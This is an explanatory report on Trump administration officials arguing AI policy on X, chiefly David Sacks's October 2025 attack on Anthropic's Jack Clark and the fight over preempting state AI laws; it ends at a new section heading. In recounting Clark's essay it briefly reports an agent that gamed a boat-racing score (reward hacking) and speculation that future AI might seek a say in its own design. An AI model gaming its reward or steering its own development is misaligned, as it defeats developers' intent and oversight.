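# Government Officials Fighting AI Policy Disputes on X

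## Who posts, in what office, and what the dispute is about

Since 2025, officials in Donald Trump's second administration have conducted much of their argument about artificial intelligence in public on X (formerly Twitter). They attack or defend companies, bills and campaign groups by name, and those they name often answer. The underlying dispute is over whether government should impose binding rules on the developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) and, if so, which government should do it. Six officials appear repeatedly, and their offices give them very unequal powers, so how much a message matters depends a good deal on which office its author held at the time.

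### The officials

David Sacks is the central figure. He is a venture capitalist, former PayPal executive and co-host of the podcast All-In. In December 2024 Trump, then president-elect, picked him for a new post covering AI and cryptocurrency. The formal title was Special Advisor for AI & Crypto, but most people said "AI czar". McKenzie noted in *Tech VC to be Trump's PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto 'Czar'* (2024) that the job was advisory and needed no Senate confirmation. It also came with no agency to run.

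Sacks held the post as a special government employee, a temporary official limited to 130 days of service in any 365. A September letter from Senator Warren's office (2025) explained that any day with pay, or with more than trivial work, counts towards the limit, and that in exchange the ethics rules are looser than for regular staff. *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026), a list from the Revolving Door Project, a hostile watchdog, correctly notes that Sacks was still in the post well over 130 days after his appointment. This does not show a breach, because the cap applies to days worked and Sacks did not work his consecutively.

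On 25 March 2026, the White House named the first 13 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of mostly outside experts, and confirmed Sacks as one of its two co-chairs. On 26 March he told Bloomberg Television that his time as a special government employee was over, and Bose reported for Reuters that he was stepping down as czar. An administration official confirmed this to The Daily Signal. But in the Fox Business article *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*, a senior presidential adviser said that "David will always be his crypto and AI czar". The order that created the council does not settle whether he left the post, since it gives a co-chair's seat to whoever is Special Advisor for AI & Crypto, the title he was reportedly giving up.

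Both "former AI czar" and "adviser" are accurate, since he left that office but went on advising, without pay, as co-chair. CBS News still called him the "top Trump adviser on AI" in September 2026, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). The next month, Trump put Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence since August, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Duster's report for NPR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), used the old title for Clayton in its headline.

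Michael Kratsios, the other co-chair, is Assistant to the President for Science and Technology and director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Senate confirmed him as director in March 2025, and unlike Sacks he is a regular official with a standing office. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was the senior White House policy adviser on AI for about eighteen months. He announced in a social media post on 6 June 2026 that he would leave at the end of that month, as Reuters reported in *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). He left to start an outside institution for AI policy, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, so anything he has posted since is the view of a well-connected private citizen.

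The other three can do more than advise. Pete Hegseth has run the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, since January 2025, and was still running it on 1 December 2026 (Myers, *Is the Defense Department really cutting 20% of its generals?*, Defense One, 2026). His department buys AI systems and can also exclude sellers. One way is the supply chain risk designation, a procurement measure that lets the government exclude a supplier an adversary might use for sabotage. Hegseth used it against the AI developer Anthropic in the February 2026 posts that announced a ban on the company.

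Emil Michael, a former chief business officer at Uber, is Hegseth's under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The Senate confirmed him 54 to 43 on 14 May 2025, MeriTalk reported, and he was sworn in six days later. He has also sat on Clayton's task force since October 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

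Howard Lutnick has been Commerce Secretary since February 2025 and was still in office in December 2026, when the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that he would testify to a Senate committee. His department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. When the center was renamed from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, Lutnick declared that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." Within a year, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the center early versions of their models for review. In June 2026, after the government had blocked the release of Anthropic's model Mythos, Lutnick cleared companies and agencies to use it, having "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", as Zimmermann quoted him in *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (2026).

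### What the two sides want

Safety advocates, the people and groups outside government who press for rules against severe AI risks, mostly ask for disclosure and testing. California's SB 53, for example, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish the safety frameworks they follow and to report serious incidents. The law covers developers whose models exceed a compute threshold, set at 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Some advocates want more, such as government testing before release, licences, or a halt to the most advanced work. Advocates of all these measures argue on similar grounds that voluntary caution cannot be relied on, because a developer bears only part of the damage if its model helps someone build a weapon or escapes human control, and a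 firm that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Some AI companies agree in part, including Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53.

The administration began with the opposite worry. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers to run safety tests and share the results before release. Vice President JD Vance made the best-known statement of the new position on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, explaining that he had come to talk about AI opportunity (GZERO Media, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). He said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" but "by building", meaning power plants and chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). More than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States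 did not (Associated Press, 2025).

In the speech, Vance denied that "all concerns about safety go out the window". Hodges's approving column *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025) includes this qualification, but most retellings omit it. Vance also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their future competitors. Officials later made this argument against Anthropic by name, starting with Sacks's accusation of fear-mongering in October 2025.

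The AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, listed more than 90 federal initiatives to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and strengthen the country's position abroad. Trump launched it at an event that Sacks's podcast co-hosted. Goldman, who was there, described the event in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* (2025) as a victory lap for "accelerationists", people who want AI developed and deployed as fast as possible. She put Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios at the front of that camp. They argue that faster progress brings economic growth, scientific discovery and national advantage, and that if AI beyond human ability is coming anyway, the United States should reach it before China does. An administration official told Smith, for *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* (2025), that Trump became more interested in AI when he saw how much more AI companies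 could invest than carmakers, and many in the administration credited AI with virtually all of the country's growth. If they are right, a rule that delays a model or a data centre also slows growth, which advocates of such rules seldom take into account.

The plan supported some kinds of safety work. It called for research into how to interpret and control AI systems, and for federal evaluation of frontier models for national security risks. But it opposed "burdensome" regulation, and by then most AI regulation was coming from the states.

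### Why the fight moved to the states

Congress had passed no general AI law and Biden's order had been revoked, so anyone who wanted binding duties on developers had to go to a state legislature. A large state's law also has effects well beyond its borders, because developers will rarely build separate models for California and Texas. Advocates saw state laws as a way around a stalled Congress. The administration thought that any of the fifty legislatures could slow a national industry, and that the strictest would in effect set the national standard.

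Its answer was preemption, which means federal law overriding state law. In July 2025, however, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that December Republican lawmakers removed a similar provision from the annual defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order on the subject, which he and Sacks had quietly scaled back beforehand, according to Smith. The order told federal agencies to challenge state laws. It did not preempt those laws, although Fox Business described it that way, because a president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order. In March 2026 the White House published a national policy framework that asked for a single nationwide standard. As of July 2026, the Revolving Door Project described full preemption as still "unrealized".

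Meanwhile, officials pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills with safety and transparency requirements, according to an Axios report that Platformer cites in *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. (Platformer's columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) The lawmakers belonged to the president's party, which is one reason the dispute does not split neatly along party lines.

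### Capture, altruists and doomers

Three terms recur constantly in the posts. The first is regulatory capture, which occurs when regulation serves the firms it is meant to restrain. In the officials' version, a rich company talks up the dangers of AI and wins rules that cost every developer about the same to follow, which smaller rivals struggle to afford. This does happen in other industries. Whether it applies here depends mostly on how a law treats small firms. Advocates of such laws reply that thresholds like those in SB 53 exempt start-ups, though sceptics can answer that thresholds rarely stay where legislators first set them.

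Critics also make the opposite charge, that firms have captured the government by getting it to write no rules at all. The Revolving Door Project counts 12 of PCAST's 13 members as executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. That count may be a little high, since two of the twelve run nuclear energy companies. Still, Taylor's *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026) found only one university scientist on the council, compared with eight of 15 members in Trump's first term.

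Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Its donors have paid for much of the research and advocacy on AI safety. Supporters regard this funding as ordinary philanthropy for a neglected problem, while several officials see a small, wealthy network passing off its own concerns as the public's. "Doomer" is a hostile label for people who warn that AI could cause catastrophe or human extinction. Sacks combined this label with the criticism of EA's network in the phrase "doomer industrial complex".

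### What a post on X is

The PCAST appointments show how officials use posts on X alongside older forms of government communication. The legal act was an executive order, which Trump signed on 23 January 2025 and the Federal Register printed eight days later as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025). The White House named the members fourteen months afterwards in a release, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026). The co-chairs then posted about it. Kratsios wrote on X that the council "unites America's brightest minds", a line that Scientific American (2026) quoted, and Sacks wrote that it would help America lead and win. Neither post had any legal effect, but both showed how the two men wanted readers to take the news.

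Officials can post without waiting for an order or a press release. A press office normally checks a release, and government lawyers review an order before the president signs it, but an official can post from a phone in a minute without asking anyone. Some do clear their posts with colleagues, though readers usually can't tell. Posts are also shorter than speeches. Vance's Paris speech ran to 2,364 words by the count in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), which left room for his caveat about safety. Most posts are a few sentences long, and other people copy the sharpest one.

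X's quote posts also suit quarrels because they place an official's comment above a copy of someone else's message, showing followers exactly whom the official is attacking. The target can reply in front of the same readers. Those readers include AI company staff, technology reporters and congressional aides, many of whom treat an official's post as a sign of what the government will do. Reporters then quote the post in articles, where people who don't use X see it. Elon Musk, who owns X, also has a stake in the dispute because he controls the AI developer xAI.

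Many officials have both a government account and a personal one, often with a following that predates the job. The account's label does not settle whether an official is speaking for the government. In *Lindke v. Freed* (2024), a case about a city manager who blocked a critic on Facebook, the Supreme Court held that an official's social media activity counts as state action only if the official had actual authority to speak for the government on the matter and purported to use it. An adviser's jibe at a company from a personal account would probably fail that test, while a cabinet secretary's announcement of a decision about his own department's contracts would be much more likely to pass.

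Trump posts mainly on Truth Social, which his media company runs. WYSU's *Trump names Jay Clayton to serve as director of national intelligence* (2026) reported that he used it in June 2026 to announce Clayton's nomination. In September he used it to call the fear that superintelligent AI might threaten human existence a hoax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026). His posts reach X within minutes as screenshots and reposts, and officials there add comments and sometimes orders of their own.

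## October 2025: David Sacks, Jack Clark and the charge of fear-mongering

On 13 October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published the text of a talk he had given at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, California. David Sacks attacked it on X the next day. Over the following week, Sriram Krishnan, the investor Reid Hoffman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined the argument, which soon had little to do with what Clark had written.

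### What Clark argued

In *Import AI 431*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2025) titled the talk "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He began by recalling that as a child he feared the shapes in his dark bedroom were creatures, then turned on the light and saw clothes on a chair. He argued that people in 2025 have also turned on the light, but they see "true creatures", meaning powerful and somewhat unpredictable AI systems. Without naming anyone, he complained that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is only a tool. So Clark had questioned his opponents' motives before Sacks questioned his.

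The optimism in the title is mostly about how far and how fast the technology will advance. Clark covered data centres as a journalist and joined OpenAI soon after its founding. For more than a decade he had watched new abilities appear as developers trained systems with more computing power, and he saw no technical obstacle ahead. He was also hopeful that people could get such systems to work for them, but warned that success was not certain.

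Clark's fear came from the way developers make these systems. They set up the conditions for training, and something complex grows that nobody designed in detail or can fully explain. His example came from a December 2016 blog post that he and Amodei published while working at OpenAI, about a program that had learned to play a boat-racing video game. The program's goal was a high score, so it kept circling through the same high-scoring barrel, crashing into walls and catching fire on each lap, instead of finishing the race. Clark argued that a language model has the same problem, because the reward it learns from only roughly matches what its developers mean by being helpful.

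Clark had two newer worries. Anthropic's latest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed more signs of "situational awareness", meaning it sometimes behaved as though it knew it was an AI tool. Clark added that his argument did not depend on whether such a system is conscious. AI tools had also begun to write parts of the software that developers use to build the next generation, and Clark could not rule out that a later system would want a say in its own design. This is the essay's most speculative step, and he admitted that no system did so yet.

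Clark sounded alarmed but asked for little. He wanted AI developers to listen to labour groups, religious leaders and the wider public, and he wanted the public to force companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. He named no bill and did not call for licences or a pause. A suspicious reader could still find a political plan near the end, where he predicted "some crisis", said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", and urged having transparency rules ready beforehand.

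### The week on X

On Tuesday 14 October, Sacks quoted Clark's post and wrote, "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported both statements by 1:15 p.m. Washington time that day. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic* noted that Sacks had used his personal account, but two days after his post, Axios's *New AI battle* (2025) described a "war of words" between Anthropic and the White House.

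Clark answered in a friendly thread, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprinted in *AI #138 Part 2*. Clark wrote that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers and had learned from working with start-ups that simple rules would help everyone if they exempted small firms. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine. He thought light rules now would make a harsh reaction later less likely, and cited the nuclear industry as an example of what to avoid. He ended by offering to work with Sacks's team.

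Clark was blunter with Bloomberg, calling the attack "perplexing" and saying that Anthropic and the administration were "extremely lined up" in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation* also quotes him asking whether Sacks had ever "published an approach for what federal regulation of AI could look like". The question was fair because Sacks was arguing for federal rules in place of state ones, and the White House did not publish its framework until five months later.

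Krishnan shared one of Sacks's posts the same week and extended the criticism from Anthropic to safety organisations in general. According to Nolan's (2025) summary in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, he argued that effective altruists and the safety lobby had long been allies of the left and were angry about their lost influence. He complained that members of an "AI safety industrial complex" were exploiting their hold on California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country".

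Elsewhere in the post, Krishnan was more measured. He granted that safety organisations employed smart people, including friends of his, who did good technical work, but he thought they hired too many people who already agreed with one another. He asked how many of their employees put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10 per cent, and why so many forecasters of AI progress were funded by groups such as Open Philanthropy, which grew out of the same circles as effective altruism. He also imagined a 1997 safety study that found Google's search algorithm to be a threat to mankind. If people had listened to such studies, he suggested, they could have stopped a lot of useful technology and handed it to America's adversaries.

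Mowshowitz replied that practically nobody had raised such an alarm about search engines, whereas people had worried about AI long before it worked. He also found it odd to expect someone who thinks the danger is small to take a job reducing it. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who disliked Sacks's post, responded to Krishnan's questions by conceding that parts of the field had leaned too heavily on forecasts of very short timelines and very high estimates of doom, and that its lobbying had influenced the Biden administration.

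On Monday 20 October Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He put Microsoft, Google and OpenAI in the same group and contrasted them with labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist", an evident jab at Musk's xAI. He disclosed that Greylock, the venture capital firm where he is a partner, had invested in Anthropic. According to Newsio's *Anthropic CEO disputes Trump AI czar David Sacks' claims* (2025), he also held shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's larger rival.

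Hoffman was probably among the least helpful defenders Anthropic could have had with this White House. Sacks ignored his argument and attacked his politics, calling him the "leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". Musk replied "Indeed." Hoffman wrote that Sacks had clearly not read the post and offered him a "professional conversation" when he was ready for one. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes a further post in which Sacks wrote that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states".

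On 14 October Sacks objected to rules that hurt start-ups. Six days later he made a new complaint, about rules that would put left-wing politics into AI models. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic backed, has no rule about a model's political slant.

Amodei responded on Tuesday 21 October with a long company statement, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). In it, he promised to correct "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic but did not mention Sacks.

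### Whether the fear was sincere

A person can spread fear sincerely, so "fear-mongering" need not mean lying. But Sacks called the fear the basis of a strategy, and Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, interpreted his core claim as being that talk of AI safety is merely a commercial tactic. The only evidence in Sacks's post about anyone's state of mind was the essay it quoted.

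Several people outside Anthropic thought that Clark meant what he wrote. Roon, a pseudonymous employee of its competitor OpenAI, found it "obvious they are sincere". Samuel Hammond, an economist at a right-leaning think tank, asked Sacks whether he had considered that Clark might be sincere. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that nobody would publish an essay so strange to ordinary readers without believing it. Albergotti, who covers technology for Semafor, concluded from years of weighing corporate claims that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

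These are only impressions. The 2016 post about the boat is better evidence, because Clark and Amodei published it more than four years before Anthropic existed. A wish to sell Claude or burden rivals cannot explain why they were already worried about machines that pursue the wrong goal, though it could have affected how forcefully they voiced that worry in 2025.

Sacks had a stronger case that Clark's fears were wrong than that they were insincere. Albergotti described Sacks as believing that AI was improving gradually in a competitive market, and that predictions that it would destroy humanity or replace most workers had turned out wrong. Albergotti added that someone might hold this view in October 2025 because models that could help with scientific discovery still failed at simple tasks, and so would need human supervision for most work. If Sacks was right, Clark was mistaken, and his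 warnings could lead to bad laws even if he was sincere. Clark answered that AI might learn to improve itself, in which case it would be hard to predict the future from the gradual progress so far. Accusing Clark of bad faith could not settle this disagreement about how AI would develop.

Some AI safety critics believed Clark and judged Anthropic more harshly for that reason. Liron Shapira, a commentator, agreed that its staff were genuinely worried but called its mission hypocritical, arguing that a company that warns about AI while building it makes it acceptable for everyone else to build it.

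### Whether the fear served a commercial strategy

Warnings about AI can be sincere and still benefit the companies that make them. 404 Media, which had no sympathy for Sacks, noted that many of the industry's fiercest critics agreed with him on this point. These critics argue that warnings about dangerous AI make the companies building it look more powerful and valuable, and that established firms then use that impression to influence the rules. As a precedent for the kind of conduct Sacks described, Gizmodo cited the early 2020s, when technology companies lobbied state legislatures across the country into passing privacy laws that the industry approved of.

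Anthropic could also gain from asking for regulation whether or not any particular law helped it. Kirsten Martin, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, said in The Hill's article *Anthropic draws fire from White House with AI warnings* that when one major company says regulation is acceptable, "it makes everyone in the industry look selfish". This would explain much of the irritation among Anthropic's competitors. Such a gain falls well short of regulatory capture, though, which requires rules that favour the firm.

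One of Anthropic's two replies was that hurting start-ups would hurt its own business, because tens of thousands of them were its customers. This is weaker than it sounds, because a start-up that pays to use Claude is no threat to Anthropic, and the worry about regulatory capture concerns start-ups that might train competing models.

The better reply was Amodei's statement that Anthropic had supported SB 53's revenue exemption and had proposed an early version of it. The exemption protects Anthropic's possible competitors as well as its customers, while Anthropic, whose revenue was by then running at $7 billion a year, would have to comply. The law was also not due to take effect until 2026, so it could not yet have constrained any start-up, and Sacks named no other law and no harmed company in his post. Whether such exemptions would keep protecting small firms became a central question in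 the licensing argument of autumn 2026.

### Whether Anthropic drove the state bills

Some facts supported Sacks. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly before it passed, although OpenAI said afterwards that it could "live with it". Months earlier, Anthropic had also lobbied members of Congress to vote against overriding state AI laws. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported this in May, citing people familiar with the effort, and added that the lobbying had annoyed White House officials.

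Anthropic had backed one state law and defended the right of states to pass others. But Sacks's claim that it was "principally responsible" for a "frenzy" would be true only if Anthropic were the main reason that legislators across the country were writing AI bills, and Gizmodo found little evidence of that. Mowshowitz went further and wrote that Anthropic had nothing to do with the origin of the main safety bills. He said the company had demanded that California weaken SB 1047, SB 53's stricter predecessor, and did not endorse it even after getting changes. He expected Anthropic to oppose most state AI bills if asked. Mowshowitz is openly hostile to Sacks, but Anthropic's record on SB 1047 does fit badly with the idea that it stirred up state regulation wherever it could.

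Many state bills also had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. That month, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one bill on children's use of chatbots and signed a milder one, after a fight between child-safety campaigners and technology lobbyists.

Mowshowitz also wrote that Sacks had praised SB 53 only the week before as a good candidate for a national framework. If accurate, this is awkward for Sacks, because it means he thought the one state bill that Anthropic had clearly endorsed was fit for the whole country, and their disagreement was mostly about which government should enact it.

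Amodei made much the same argument. He preferred a single federal standard, had proposed one months earlier and had supported California's bill only because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He described the failed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as "a single proposed amendment" on which the company had respectfully disagreed, and pointed to the Senate's lopsided vote against it. He understated how much the amendment mattered to the White House, which wanted to override state laws more than it wanted almost anything else in AI legislation. Both sides supported a federal standard in principle, but Clark and Amodei wanted the states to stay free to act until Congress had set one, while Sacks wanted to stop the states first.

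### Whether Anthropic had chosen to be a foe

On Thursday 16 October Sacks also charged that Anthropic's strategy in government affairs and the media had been to "position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration". This time he gave evidence, according to *As Anthropic tries to maintain up with OpenAI*, a reworded copy of a CNBC report. He said that Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord" and supported Kamala Harris for president, and that Anthropic had published critical op-eds and hired people from the Biden administration.

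The insult and the support for Harris show what Amodei thought of Trump, and Trump's staff could reasonably resent that, but they are little evidence of a corporate strategy. The hires are more relevant. They included Ben Buchanan, an architect of Biden's rules on exporting AI chips, who continued to oppose Trump's decisions to reverse Biden-era policy. *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, names him and other former Biden officials, but also two Republican-aligned members of Anthropic's policy staff, Benjamin Merkel and Mary Croghan. Sacks kept returning to the subject, and in March 2026 he linked the hires to an alleged Biden-era plan to confine AI to a few large companies, as MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026) recounts.

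Sacks's best evidence was that Anthropic itself had lobbied against preemption, an issue he cared about, while most of its competitors were seeking closer ties with the government.

Amodei answered with his own list. In July the Department of War had awarded Anthropic a two-year, $200 million agreement to develop prototypes for national security. Government users could run Claude on classified networks through partners such as the data company Palantir, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also used it. Federal agencies could buy Claude for $1. Anthropic had praised Trump's AI Action Plan and supported his efforts to expand energy supply, and Amodei had talked with Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania. Other Anthropic executives had joined a White House pledge on AI in healthcare and attended an event on AI education. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic, like every major AI company,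 hired from both parties, and that its advisory council included senior officials from Trump's first term.

Nearly everything on this list predates Sacks's post, so Anthropic cannot have done it to repair the damage. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* reported that Amodei had also spoken in Washington in September in support of the administration's lighter approach to regulation. A company that wanted to be the administration's enemy would hardly have courted it this much, which makes "consistently" hard to defend. But Anthropic was fighting one of the administration's main legislative goals while selling software to the government.

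### The Bloomberg column and the question of federal scrutiny

Sacks made the "foe" accusation while defending himself. The day before, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025), a Bloomberg opinion column, had presented Sacks's post as the latest sign of "a frustration that has been building for months". Reporters disagreed about what Sacks was denying. *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (Axios, 2025) described the column as arguing that the administration was targeting Anthropic because of its principles, while according to Nolan, Bloomberg had suggested that Sacks's criticism fuelled federal scrutiny of the company.

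The difference matters because an official can target a company with hostile posts alone. Showing that the posts led to scrutiny would require identifying an agency that changed its behaviour afterwards and giving some reason to think that Sacks was the cause. Neither Axios nor Nolan named an agency, an inquiry or a lost contract. Anthropic's limits on using its models for surveillance were another possible source of trouble, and Gizmodo noted that they had already caused tension with federal law enforcement.

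"Nothing could be further from the truth," Sacks replied on X. As quoted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news, he pointed out that "just a couple of months ago" the White House had approved Claude for all branches of government. Agencies could get it through an app store run by the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government. This was the $1 offer on Amodei's list, and an Anthropic representative told FedScoop that dozens of agencies had shown interest in it.

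The government approved Claude even though White House officials had been annoyed with Anthropic since at least May, so months of friction had not shut the company out. OpenAI and Google had similar deals, which suggests that Anthropic was treated the same as its competitors. Because the approval came before the October posts, it cannot show what effect they had.

The public record from that week does not establish that Sacks's criticism caused federal scrutiny. A week after the first post, Amodei was still describing the Pentagon agreement and the GSA offer as current. The GSA later removed Anthropic from its AI platform and its main purchasing schedule, which undid the approval Sacks had cited. But it acted on an order Trump gave in February 2026, during a different dispute over military use of Claude. The removal is weak evidence about the effect of Sacks's October criticism because the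 later dispute is enough to explain it.

### Why Amodei quoted Vance

Sacks, Krishnan and Hoffman argued on X, but Amodei replied on his company's website, partly because he rarely appears on X, as Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) noted the following August. A company statement also suited the people he most needed to reach. According to Axios, AI companies that lost the administration's favour risked their government contracts and their influence over policy, and 404 Media thought the statement was clearly meant to calm investors. Officials and investors needed the dollar amounts, votes and thresholds in one document. A reply on X would also have given Sacks another post to quote with a joke, as he had just done to Hoffman.

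Amodei cited Vance twice. Near the start he agreed "strongly" with the vice president's recent comments about encouraging helpful uses of AI, such as medical breakthroughs, and minimising harmful ones. At the end he quoted Vance's view that AI would "probably" both help and hurt people, and wrote that it "perfectly captures our view". Citing Vance let Amodei contradict Sacks while agreeing with someone who outranked Sacks. It also made the quarrel look like a disagreement with one adviser rather than with the president, which was much safer for a government contractor.

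But Vance's remark was so general that Sacks could have agreed with it too, and it didn't commit Vance to a position on SB 53 or state laws. Vance was also an odd ally for Anthropic, since his Paris speech in February had accused companies in general of more or less what Sacks was now accusing Anthropic of.

Amodei conceded nothing on policy. Axios judged that Anthropic was doing "damage control" while keeping to the positions it had always held. He defended SB 53 and the company's opposition to the moratorium. Although his statement was about agreement, he also restated a serious disagreement, arguing that the real danger to America's lead was the sale of American chips to Chinese data centres. He cited two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley, in support. This was probably his most useful argument, because Anthropic had been accused of helping China by slowing American companies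 down, and Amodei could answer that it had given up revenue by refusing to sell its services to companies under Chinese control.

His concessions were mostly about what the company had to prove. By listing its services to Trump's agenda, he accepted that a private company should be able to show it was on the administration's side. He also treated the "woke" charge as a reasonable question and answered it with data, without asking what political bias had to do with SB 53. A study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, had found Anthropic's main model less politically biased than most major competitors, and a Stanford study of how users perceived bias had given no reason to single the company out.

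He also did not defend Clark's argument. The statement referred to "risks and benefits" in general terms but did not mention AI systems with goals of their own or machines that might help design their successors. Sacks had called those fears a pretence. Anthropic's chief executive had shared them since at least 2016, but he replied by describing the company's contracts, hiring and revenue. This was a sensible way to protect the business, but it meant that Anthropic's official answer hardly addressed the accusation of insincerity.

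Reporters described the result differently. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) treated it as resistance, while 404 Media wrote that Amodei "directly grovels to Trump". Sacks was not persuaded. Fortune's *Anthropic clash with U.S. government shows its failure* (June 2026) reported that he had repeatedly made the same accusation of regulatory capture, and he was still making it on his podcast in August 2026.

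## Lawmakers and governors who post for state AI laws

State AI laws had defenders in office, and some of the loudest were Republicans, though Sacks blamed one company for the laws' spread. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a congresswoman from Georgia, and Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, both used X to oppose federal preemption of these laws, which Trump wanted. Trump's allies tried and failed twice in 2025 to get preemption through Congress, and in December he tried an executive order.

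### Greene and the ten-year moratorium

The first attempt was a clause in the "One Big Beautiful Bill", the budget bill that carried most of Trump's tax and spending plans. The clause barred states for ten years from "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating artificial intelligence models". The House passed the bill by one vote on 22 May 2025, and Greene voted for it.

On 3 June she wrote on X that she had not known about the clause and was "adamantly OPPOSED" to it. She "would have voted NO" had she known, she wrote in the post, which the Washington Examiner quoted. She called the clause a violation of states' rights and said tying the states' hands was "potentially dangerous" because nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. Safety advocates make a similar argument. She said she would vote against the bill if the Senate sent it back with the clause still in it.

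A politician looks bad when she admits that she did not know what she was voting for, which makes the story easier to believe. She told it again two days later while chairing a House hearing on AI, saying she had thought she was voting on taxes, energy and border security, MeriTalk reported. But hundreds of state leaders had criticised the clause after the House vote, according to PolitiFact, so anyone who had voted for it needed an explanation.

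Despite her threat, House Speaker Mike Johnson suggested the next day that the clause would stay. He considered it vital to national security, Caldwell (2025) reported in *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. NOTUS found that other Republicans, including senators, had concerns similar to hers.

The clause ran into trouble in the Senate mostly for other reasons. Republicans were passing the bill through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority but, under the Byrd Rule, excludes provisions that are not really about the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to satisfy the rule by tying the moratorium to federal grants for AI and broadband. Axios (2025) reported that this backfired. The bill provided $500 million for AI deployment, but campaign groups warned that states that regulated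 AI could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme, which gave senators a reason to dislike the clause even if they had no opinion about AI.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the clause's loudest Republican opponent, agreed with Cruz on Sunday 29 June to shorten the ban to five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, images and likenesses. But states would have had to prove that those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and Axios (2025) reported that this wording quickly drew objections. Advocates said Tennessee could lose its protections for children and artists. Blackburn dropped the deal on Monday and joined two Democrats, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, in an amendment to delete the clause.

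By Monday night, at least four Republicans publicly opposed the moratorium clause, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025). Together with the 47 senators on the Democratic side, they made a majority. The next day, only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the clause. Most Republicans abandoned it only when it was already beaten, so the 99 to 1 result, which Amodei later cited against Sacks, makes preemption look less popular among senators than it was.

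Greene celebrated online that "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now" (The Markup, 2025). Her June post had threatened to change only her own vote, but the threat was serious because the House had passed the bill by one vote. She never had to carry it out, because the bill came back to the House without the clause and she voted for it.

### Chris Murphy and Yann LeCun

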